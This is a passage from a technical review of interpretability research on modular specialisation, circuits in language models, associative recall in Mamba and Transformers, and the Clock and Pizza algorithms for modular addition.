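Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two recurrent modules of 25 units each. Each module saw one handwritten digit and had to recognise it, but the correct answer also depended on whether the other digit was odd or even. Ideally, the modules would exchange a single bit and otherwise work alone. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. With fully connected modules,

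Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

They measured specialisation by probing each module for each digit, by ablating modules, and by correlating activations with one digit held fixed. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly on all three measures. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. A high Q might not be enough because, by the formula, a Q of 0.4 still allows one in nine of the possible connections between modules. That is about 69 in each direction, and the modules can send far more than one bit through them.

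The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, so that knowing one helped to predict the other. They specialised more when units or connections were scarce. If each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules was decisive. If both modules saw both digits, their size mattered instead, and they specialised when a single module became too small to recognise both digits. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changed over time within a single run, depending on when information arrived and how much the modules could exchange. Their networks were deliberately simple, so the thresholds may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the same module was specialised under some conditions and not under others, so its position in the design is not enough to infer its role.

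A task with separable parts isn't enough to make a network divide into separate functional parts either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to hold two independent items in memory. Their units responded to mixtures of both items unless training also penalised the information shared by two predefined groups of units. With the penalty, the groups specialised in function before the connections reflected the division.

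Imposing groups on a network's weights has had mixed results. Filan and colleagues lost little accuracy when they encouraged clusters in small MLPs. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and does not give the groups meaningful roles. Its method instead makes groups of units compete for inputs during training, and the activity of the resulting groups correlated with particular classes of input.

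### Sparse weights and several tasks at once

The strongest recent evidence for functional modules comes from *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (2026), in which Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained MLPs with three hidden layers to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. Each function had its own block of outputs, but no hidden units were assigned to particular functions. An L1 penalty added the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which pushes many weights to zero.

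To find the weights that mattered for a rule, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the outputs for that rule changed. They then kept up to a quarter of the weights in each weight matrix, those with the largest effects, and switched off the rest all at once. The remaining subnetwork kept most of its accuracy on its own rule and lost accuracy on the others.

Without the L1 penalty, the selected weights were numerous and only partly preserved the rule. With a fairly strong penalty, far fewer weights preserved nearly all of the accuracy. An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights and so shrinks them without removing them, worked less well. The researchers also scored how far the importance of the selected weights was concentrated on single rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score at the end of training was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88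 with the fairly strong L1 penalty. The first layer remained much less specialised. The separate output blocks may have contributed to the specialisation, since Csordás and colleagues had found that separate outputs discourage sharing, but the networks without a penalty had the same blocks and specialised much less.

Shi and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a small two-layer Transformer, trained 23 times. They again found subsets of weights that preserved one rule better than the others, though the difference varied from rule to rule. This is evidence that such subsets are not unique to MLPs. The researchers varied the penalty only in the MLPs, so the experiment does not show that sparsity causes the subsets in Transformers. It also does not match any part of one architecture to a part of the other, because the subsets consist of individual weights selected from every weight matrix.

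The researchers also tested whether the subsets could work as building blocks. They gave a and b to the addition subset, then passed its output, together with a, to the multiplication subset. This computed a(a + b), and with the stronger penalties it was at least as accurate as the full network. The addition subset can therefore add in a new setting. But the researchers themselves converted the intermediate result into zeros and ones and fed it back in, so the experiment does not show whether the intact network uses its adder when it computes a(a + b). The duplicate adders that Csordás and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that it does. Csordás's group suspected that it is hard for networks to learn to route different data to the same weights.

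In all these experiments, the designers chose the subtasks in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of subtasks for a language model trained on general text.

### Circuits for different tasks in one language model

Researchers who study language models usually pick a behaviour and look for a circuit that accounts for it. They commonly check that the behaviour suffers without the circuit and that the circuit can produce it alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) added two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same components matter across examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning that disabling it harms its own task more than disabling another task's circuit does.

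They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit was the set of components they kept in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with the individual units inside the MLP blocks. They also used two estimation methods, and each cell below lists the two results in the same order.

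| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Ablating them usually did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size, so they would have passed an ordinary ablation test. But ablating the circuit for an unrelated task did almost as much harm. Circuits made of individual units were much more specific, but they shared few units from one example to the next.

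Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers ablated only the heads and blocks in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, ablating the components exclusive to its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Self-repair, in which the remaining components compensate for a missing one, might hide some specific roles in this test.

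In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such components may do general work that every task needs. They also point out that this reuse could help a model generalise, in which case it would be wrong to expect each task to have its own circuit.

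Overlap between the circuits for two tasks may therefore not show that the tasks share an algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's name-completion circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions. The same caution applies to comparisons between architectures. If two models have similar circuits for the same task, a researcher should check whether their circuits for different tasks are any less similar.

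The circuit found for a task also depends on the estimation method. When the two methods were applied to heads and blocks for the same task, only 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Two published circuits may therefore differ because of the methods rather than the networks.

### More features than units

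Attention heads and MLP blocks may each serve several tasks because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions are not all perpendicular. As Li and Subramani note, two tasks that depend on different features in the same MLP block will then share that block even if their computations are unrelated.

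Two units can hold three features, for example, if the directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−½, √3/2),  f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only f₂ is present, the readout for f₂ is ¼ + ¾ = 1. The readouts for f₁ and f₃ are both −½, which the ReLU turns into 0. The next layer therefore reads each feature correctly when it occurs alone. If f₁ and f₂ are both present, each has a readout of only ½, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together.

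Neither unit has a single role. The first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Ablating the second unit makes f₂ and f₃ indistinguishable, but the unit isn't dedicated to either feature. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would change what each unit responds to but none of the readouts, much as in the two adding networks. A unit-by-unit comparison would therefore not show that the features are the same.

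Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Some of the work that Sharkey and colleagues review suggests that a single representation may also span several layers. The heads, blocks and layers that a designer defines may not match the network's functional parts.

If superposition were the main obstacle, circuits made of features should be consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. The feature circuits were about as specific as circuits made of single units, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's normal accuracy, and only slightly more consistent. The result is preliminary and comes from one model. The autoencoders may have failed to find the features the model uses, or the model may rely on different features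 for different examples of the same task.

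## Experiments that change one part and train the network again

If a component takes part in many tasks, its role is hard to find by looking inside a trained network. Researchers can instead leave the component out of the design, train the new network from scratch and see what it fails to learn. They keep the data, training procedure and network size the same so that, ideally, the missing component is the only difference.

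Retraining a network without a part tests whether the task can be done without it. Ablation doesn't test this, because the remaining weights still suit a network that has the part, whereas retraining lets them adapt to its absence. If the retrained network succeeds, the task doesn't require the part, although the original network may well have used it. If it fails, there may be no weights that solve the task without the part, or training may have missed them.

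### Associative recall

Many experiments of this kind use a small memory task, associative recall. The network reads a list of pairs and then one of the earlier symbols again:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier in the sequence. The first C is the key, 3 is its value, and the final C is the query. Researchers draw new pairs at random for every sequence, so the network can't memorise them. A language model needs the same ability to predict, for example, a person's surname when their unfamiliar first name appears a second time.

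The task is older than today's language models, but *Zoology*, a 2023 study by Simran Arora and colleagues, made it a standard way to compare their architectures. The study used a version with several queries per sequence. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025), Transformers in that study solved the task in every setting, while the newer recurrent models seemed to need a hidden dimension about as large as the sequence length.

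A Transformer can solve the task with two layers of attention, using a procedure that researchers call induction. In the first layer, a head copies each token to the position after it, so the position of the 3 also holds the information that C came before. In the second layer, a head at the final C gives most of its weight to the position with that information and copies the 3. One layer of attention isn't enough, because a head at the final C can find the earlier C, but that position holds no information about the token after it.

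The alternative to induction is direct retrieval, in which a single layer finds the answer and writes it at the query's position.

### Which architectures use induction

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained seven architectures on recall and used interchange interventions to find out which procedure each had learned. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) The networks had two layers and differed mainly in the component that moves information between tokens:

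- Attention uses ordinary attention.
- Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a cheaper form of attention that has a memory of fixed size.
- Mamba combines a short convolution with a state space model in every layer, and has no separate MLP layers.
- DeltaNet has a memory that erases a key's old value before it stores a new one.
- H3 is a state space model from before Mamba.
- Hyena and BaseConv rely on convolutions.

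Each sequence contained 32 pairs and one query, with 8,192 possible symbols. The researchers trained every architecture at five widths and a range of learning rates, and analysed the best network at each width.

They first replaced the key in the list. In the example, C 3 might become B 3, so that the final C matches nothing. They then restored the original sequence's activations between the two layers, at one position only. If restoring them at the value's position brings back the right answer, the first layer must already have copied the key there, as induction requires. If the query's position brings it back, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If the key's position brings it back, the second layer retrieves the answer by itself.

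This table gives the probability, in percent, that the networks of width 256 assigned to the right answer.

| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
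| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieve directly in the first layer. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so we can learn little from their rows. Based and Mamba both perform well, but the information that matters is in a different place in each.

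The results of retraining with one layer instead of two fit this explanation. Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy with one layer, slightly more than its 91.25% with two. Attention and Based failed to learn the task with one layer, as expected of architectures that need a layer for each step.

### What the short convolution does in Mamba

Based and Mamba were the two best alternatives to attention, and both contain short convolutions. Mamba's convolution normally covers four tokens, the current one and the three before it. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba with convolutions over three tokens, two tokens or one, and with no convolution. Mamba could still learn recall with a convolution over two tokens, but performance fell to near zero with one. A convolution over one token can't combine a token with the one before it, so the convolution seems to matter because it gives access to the previous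 token.

This shows that Mamba needed the convolution to learn the task in these experiments, but not what the convolution did. To find out, the researchers took the unmodified Mamba networks, replaced the key as before, and restored only the convolution's output at a single position.

Ten of the networks had learned enough for the test to be informative. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution had moved information about the key to the next key, which in the example is the F after C 3. At F, the convolution covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the state space model can store the key and its value together. In the tenth network, the second layer's convolution had moved the key information to the value. The ten networks differed in width and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed, but it does show that the architecture alone doesn't determine where the information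 goes.

Mamba's direct retrieval therefore has two steps. The convolution brings the key and value together, and the state space model retrieves the value when the key appears again. The earlier interventions couldn't reveal this because they only changed activations between layers, and both steps happen within a single layer. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, if induction means any procedure that associates and then retrieves.

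Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how the two components can cooperate. They analysed a simplified Mamba with one layer, no nonlinear functions and a memory that doesn't fade. In the easiest case, the vectors xₜ for different tokens are perpendicular and have length 1. A convolution over two tokens makes both xₜ and xₜ₋₁ available at position t. The part of the memory that matters is a table h, and each step adds the current token to it, filed under the previous one:

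hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + xₜ xₜ₋₁ᵀ

To look up a query q, the network multiplies the table by it:

hₜ q = Σ xᵢ (xᵢ₋₁ · q)

If q is C, the product in brackets is 1 where the previous token was C and 0 everywhere else, so only the 3 is left.

Without the convolution, what this simplified network stores for each token depends only on that token. The memory is a sum with one term per token, so the order of the tokens makes no difference. The lists A 2 C 3 and A 3 C 2 would leave the same memory, even though C's value is 3 in the first and 2 in the second. Koren and colleagues found that their simplified Mamba recalled almost perfectly with a two-token convolution and failed completely without it. The argument about order doesn't extend to the full Mamba, whose memory fades as new tokens arrive. Fading makes the memory depend on the order of the tokens, which a network might be able to use.

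They also checked whether trained networks work this way. Reversible mixing can change the weights, as in the two adding networks, so they calculated products of weight matrices that it leaves unchanged rather than looking for the exact weights of the theoretical solution. In a linear network trained on recall, those products had almost exactly the predicted structure.

In Koren and colleagues' account, the key and value meet at the value's position rather than at the next key. The length of the convolution may explain the difference. From the next key, a two-token convolution reaches back only to the value, whereas Mamba's usual four-token convolution also reaches the key before it.

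### Another task, another mechanism

Arora and colleagues' second task, Associative Treecall, shows that Mamba can associate two tokens without its convolution, which the recall experiments alone might seem to rule out. In this task the key and value can be any distance apart, and grammar determines which tokens belong together. The researchers compare it to reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and then saying who ate the chicken. Instead of English sentences, the task uses strings of symbols from an artificial grammar that arranges them in a tree. At the end, the network is shown one of the symbols again and has to give its parent in the tree.

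Mamba with its convolution matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Most architectures used the same mechanism as they had for recall. Arora and colleagues retrained Mamba without the convolution, and it did somewhat worse. At width 256, however, it scored 93.4%, ahead of the complete Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%.

The retrained network also worked differently. Restoring the activations between the layers at the value's position now recovered most of the lost performance. Without the convolution, Mamba had learned two-layer induction like the Transformer's, in which the first layer carries the key information to the value and the second retrieves it.

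Some of the success on Treecall may come from memorisation, since the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible query-and-answer pairs out of training, Attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on pairs it had seen and 68.1% on new ones. The other architectures also did much worse on new pairs.

When retrained without the convolution, Mamba fails at recall but does only a little worse at Treecall. Both results can be correct, because they concern whether each task requires the convolution when the rest of Mamba is available. Neither shows what the convolution did in the original network. The retrained Treecall network solves the task by other means, so only interventions on the original could show how the original worked.

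What each of Mamba's components contributes also depends on the task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained Mamba on sequences in which two symbols follow a number. Each symbol stands for a function, and the network has to apply both functions to the number. When the researchers blocked every route by which the state space model could carry the number or the symbols to later positions, the output hardly changed. They then replaced the activations just after the convolution with those from a sequence that had a different pair of symbols. In nearly all cases, the output changed to the answer for that other sequence. The state space model, which performs the retrieval in recall tasks, contributed very little here.

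The convolution makes some tasks harder. It gives different weights to different positions, so it turns 1 2 3 and 3 2 1 into different mixtures. Chen and colleagues found that Mamba had difficulty matching a sequence with its reverse, which a Transformer did easily. They added a connection that lets tokens and information about their positions bypass the convolution, and Mamba improved substantially. The modified network still had its convolution, but it also had access to unmixed tokens, which the original had lacked.

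### Conflicting results on the same component

Okpekpe and Orvieto also retrained Mamba without its convolution, but its recall barely fell. One-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. It also scored 98% without its gate, a component that scales the state space model's output.

The same researchers made the opposite change, adding a short convolution to a one-layer Transformer, which raised its score from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution to the attention keys alone was enough. The key at the position of the 3 then includes C, so the head can find it in one step. Applying the convolution only to the attention queries left the score at 2%. A short convolution can evidently supply the associating step where an architecture lacks one, even if Mamba can sometimes do without the convolution. In 2025 Allen-Zhu and Alfarano also added short convolutions, which they call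 Canon layers, to various architectures. Arora and colleagues cite them among several groups who note that this component is important.

Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute many such disagreements to the learning rate, the step size η in training. In more than 3,000 runs, attention learned recall at a wide range of rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates and close to the maximum in a narrow window. The rates that *Zoology* tried could have missed this window, which would make a badly tuned architecture look incapable.

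It isn't clear that the learning rate explains the conflict over Mamba's convolution. Arora and colleagues tried rates across a thousandfold range, although a coarse search could still miss a narrow range of rates that work. The studies also differed greatly in how much they trained the networks. Arora and colleagues trained each network on 16 passes through about 100,000 sequences with one query each, so it received feedback on about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto used 50 passes through 100,000 sequences with 4 to 64 queries each, which makes 20 million to 320 million answers. Neither study tested whether the amount of training explains their conflicting results.

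### Changing more than one part

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tried to separate the effects of several components by switching them on and off, separately and together, in networks of a fixed size. The main networks are tiny, with one layer, a width of 32 and a memory of 1,024 numbers. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

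One set of networks follows RWKV-7, a recurrent design. The researchers varied the short convolution and also a rule that erases what the memory holds under a key, similar to the rule in DeltaNet. These are the average accuracies over ten seeds for recall with 32 pairs:

| | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without erasing | 0.390 | 0.958 |
| With erasing | 0.653 | 0.992 |

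Erasing adds 26 percentage points of accuracy to a network without the convolution, but only 3 to a network with it. The convolution adds 57 points without erasing and 34 with it. Some of this difference arises because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Still, how much either component contributes to recall depends on whether the other is present. Someone who studied erasing only in networks with the convolution would think it hardly matters.

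Arora and colleagues found a similar dependence by accident. They had mistakenly given every architecture explicit information about token positions, which only Attention was supposed to have. When they retrained the models without it, Attention fell from 100% to 5.6% on recall at width 256, while the state space models generally did better. Attention depended heavily on the position information in this task, whereas a recurrent network reads its tokens in order anyway.

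Boesch and Wee also tested the effect of the learning rate. In a version of DeltaNet with a decaying memory, adding the convolution raised accuracy from 0.518 to 0.983 when both networks used the same rate, but only from 0.870 to 0.999 when each used the best rate found for it. This supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's view that poor tuning can exaggerate a part's importance. But tuning didn't make up for removing the convolution from a network modelled on Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. Without it, accuracy never exceeded 0.172 at any learning rate they tried, compared with 0.592 with the convolution at the shared rate. This is weaker evidence about Mamba-2 itself, because their version evidently trained less well than the official one, which scored 0.867 on the same test.

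Their experiments also show why comparisons need to control for the random seed. With three seeds, letting DeltaNet's memory decay appeared to lower accuracy by 32 points. With 20 seeds, average accuracy was 0.518 with decay and 0.561 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual networks without decay scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.93.

### Size and trainability

Experimenters try to compare networks of the same size, but they can match size in more than one way. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared a Transformer with three versions of Mamba on copying a string of text.

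| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba, deeper | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba, wider | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The deeper and the wider Mamba both have as many parameters as the Transformer, but the experiment suggests that copying requires attention if the Transformer is compared with the deeper one, and that it doesn't if the comparison is with the wider one. On recall, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the Transformer needs depth rather than width, since a single layer of attention failed at every width they tried.

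Koren and colleagues' theory explains why width matters so much for Mamba. A wider network has a larger memory, and stored pairs interfere with one another when the memory is too small. For recall with F pairs and V possible symbols, their simplified Mamba should succeed with a probability of about

Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Here D is the width, N is the number of memory entries per channel, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With 16 pairs, 1,024 symbols and N = 16, the formula gives 19% at width 16 and 97% at width 64. The best of several trained networks at each size closely matched the predicted curve. If removing a component also shrinks the memory, the network may therefore fail because of the smaller memory rather than the loss of the component's own function.

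A large network can hide a component's contribution. At width 128, all of Boesch and Wee's designs solved recall at every load they tested, so removing the convolution or the erasing rule no longer made any difference.

Even a network of the right size may fail because of how researchers trained it. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer networks only four pairs to remember, but put distracting tokens between the pairs and the query. Networks with attention solved this perfectly. Every recurrent design they tested stayed at chance, about 2%, even with sequences of only 64 tokens. One of those designs had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly without the distractors. These failures alone don't show that recurrent networks can't do the task.

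The researchers then kept the architecture and changed only the training, by varying the distance between the pairs and the query. The same design could now reach 100%, and seven of ten seeds scored above 80%. When they kept the distance fixed and gave feedback on more answers per sequence, only one of ten seeds scored above 80%. This is some reason to doubt that extra feedback explains the conflict over Mamba's convolution, though the tasks are different.

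Longer sequences needed more careful training. At 512 tokens, all six networks failed when the distance grew on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it grew only while the network's accuracy held up.

A part looks more necessary if the network still fails without it under training that is known to work. Boesch and Wee tested this on a harder version of the task, in which the distractors reuse the original keys with different values. With a schedule that gradually increased the distance, nine of ten networks with the short convolution learned the task, while none of the ten without it did.

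## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Researchers have to find the original network's algorithm to learn how it worked, because retraining can't reveal this. They can sometimes find it almost completely when the task is small and they understand the mathematics behind it. They run every possible input, describe the units with formulas, and check whether the formulas reproduce the network's behaviour. They can then ask directly whether two architectures use the same algorithm.

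Much of this work uses modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with a modulus of 12. Eleven hours after four o'clock is three o'clock, because 4 + 11 = 15, and dividing 15 by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

### The Clock

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer Transformer adds numbers modulo 113. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums outside the training set rose sharply to nearly 100%.

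The algorithm they found, now called the Clock, puts each number at an angle on a circle. With a modulus of 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 4 is at 120° and 11 is at 330°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

4 → (−0.50, 0.87),  11 → (0.87, −0.50)

It then adds the two angles, u and v, using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

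sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by multiplying its coordinates by those of this point and adding the products. 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

A score of 0.87 is only slightly below 1, so the network uses several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. On a circle where neighbouring numbers are 150° apart, 2 and 4 score −0.87 and 3 still scores 1. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer, 3, and 0 for its neighbours, 2 and 4. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes this as constructive interference at the right answer and destructive interference elsewhere.

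The Clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. An MLP layer can't do this directly because it adds its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, but an attention head can because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the tokens. The Clock therefore suggests that attention does the multiplication, which researchers can test by fixing the attention weights so that they don't depend on the tokens.

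### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, ran this test with a modulus of 59. They fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so attention could only add the tokens' vectors. The network still learned the task perfectly, but with a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. For 4 and 11, the midpoint is (x, y) = (0.18, 0.18), which lies in the direction of 45°, half of the 90° that the network needs. Every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so each answer has its own line, like a cut through a pizza. The network then has to double the angle, and a simple way to do this approximately uses absolute values:

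|x| − |y| = 0

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.26

The result, (0, 0.26), points in the same direction as the Clock's (0, 1) but is shorter. Computing it does not require multiplying one input by the other, because two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The networks Zhong and colleagues trained used a more complicated version of this step.

The length of the result depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle, so the two algorithms give the right answer different scores:

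| Inputs | Right answer | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 and 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. An odd modulus like 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite inputs still cause problems. Extra circles also help with this, since two such inputs may be close together on another circle. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. An ordinary Transformer needed only three circles to get every sum right.

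### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests to tell the algorithms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how slightly changing each input's embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the network, affects the output. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one depends on the other. For 4 + 11, for example, the change that most raises the Clock's score for the answer 3 is in the direction (−0.50, 0.87) for the embedding of 4 and (0.87, −0.50) for that of 11. The average similarity between the two inputs' directions was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary Transformer.

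The other test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. It runs from 0, when the distance determines the score completely, to 1, when the distance has no effect. The network with fixed attention had a value of 0.17, as one would expect of a Pizza, and the ordinary Transformer had 0.85, as one would expect of a Clock.

The researchers then varied the strength of attention gradually. They replaced each attention weight M with

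αM + (1 − α)

where α = 0 gives fixed attention and α = 1 gives ordinary attention. Among networks with clean circles, there was a fairly sharp transition from the Pizza at low α to the Clock at high α. Wider networks made the transition at a higher α, which the researchers attribute to their more capable linear layers. Even if the Clock relies on attention to multiply, then, a network with working attention doesn't necessarily use it for that. Some networks may also be hybrids, with the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

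The embeddings formed clean circles in about 34% of the one-layer Transformers and in between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. In others, they formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. The Clock and the Pizza therefore can't be treated as a complete list of solutions to modular addition.

### One algorithm or several?

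Two later papers argue that these differences matter less than they seem to. The papers share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied MLPs and Transformers with one to four layers. They found that units in the first hidden layer, before the ReLU, nearly always follow a simple formula:

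cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here a and b are the inputs, w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the unit's circle, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. When the researchers replaced the units' values with fitted waves, adding waves in a + b for deeper Transformer layers, the networks stayed accurate in most of the training settings tested.

They argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. To work out 4 + 11 with a modulus of 12, one can divide the sum, 15, by 3 and by 4. The first division has remainder 0, which leaves {0, 3, 6, 9} as possible answers, and the second has remainder 3, which leaves {3, 7, 11}. Only 3 is in both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each circle still leaves a set of plausible answers that lie close together on it,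 and only the right answer is in every set.

This also explains why a few circles are enough. If the network draws m frequencies at random for modulus n, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats all others by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the researchers found the same trend in trained networks.

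The theory doesn't rule out separate Clock and Pizza algorithms. McCracken and colleagues call theirs an abstract algorithm, which different networks can implement in different ways, just as programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. Such a general description fits more networks but gives less detail about each one. The theory also fits some designs less well than others. One-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies (29 for a modulus of 59) instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

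Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. If the shifts φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the first hidden layer receives only the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, it receives the two embeddings separately. It doesn't receive the Clock's finished angle sum in either case. The researchers examined the units for one circle in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. More than 99% of the variation lay in two directions, forming the same disc as in a Pizza network. Attention in that network evidently did little of the multiplication that the Clock requires of it.

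They also trained hundreds of networks and measured how much the populations from each architecture differed, using a statistic that is close to 0 when populations are similar. The scale of the statistic varies from row to row, so the last column gives a comparison with an architecture they agree is different, an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side.

| Property | Fixed vs ordinary attention | Fixed attention vs side-by-side MLP |
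|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate each unit most | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of Transformer are very close on all measures. The first two rows support this, but the last doesn't. The researchers also report that some units in the ordinary Transformers respond partly to a + b, and that attention is a weak source of nonlinearity. Most plausibly, both designs start much as the Pizza does, and ordinary attention adds some multiplication. In that case, Zhong and colleagues' division into two algorithms would be too sharp, though the designs would still differ.

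Researchers still describe the approximate theorem's relation to the known addition algorithms differently. Nguyen (2026) says in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the theorem unified them, while *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists it as a third algorithm beside the Clock and the Pizza.

### Composing permutations

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. Adding hours on a clock means combining rotations of the hour hand. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations, form another group, and combining two permutations means doing one after the other.

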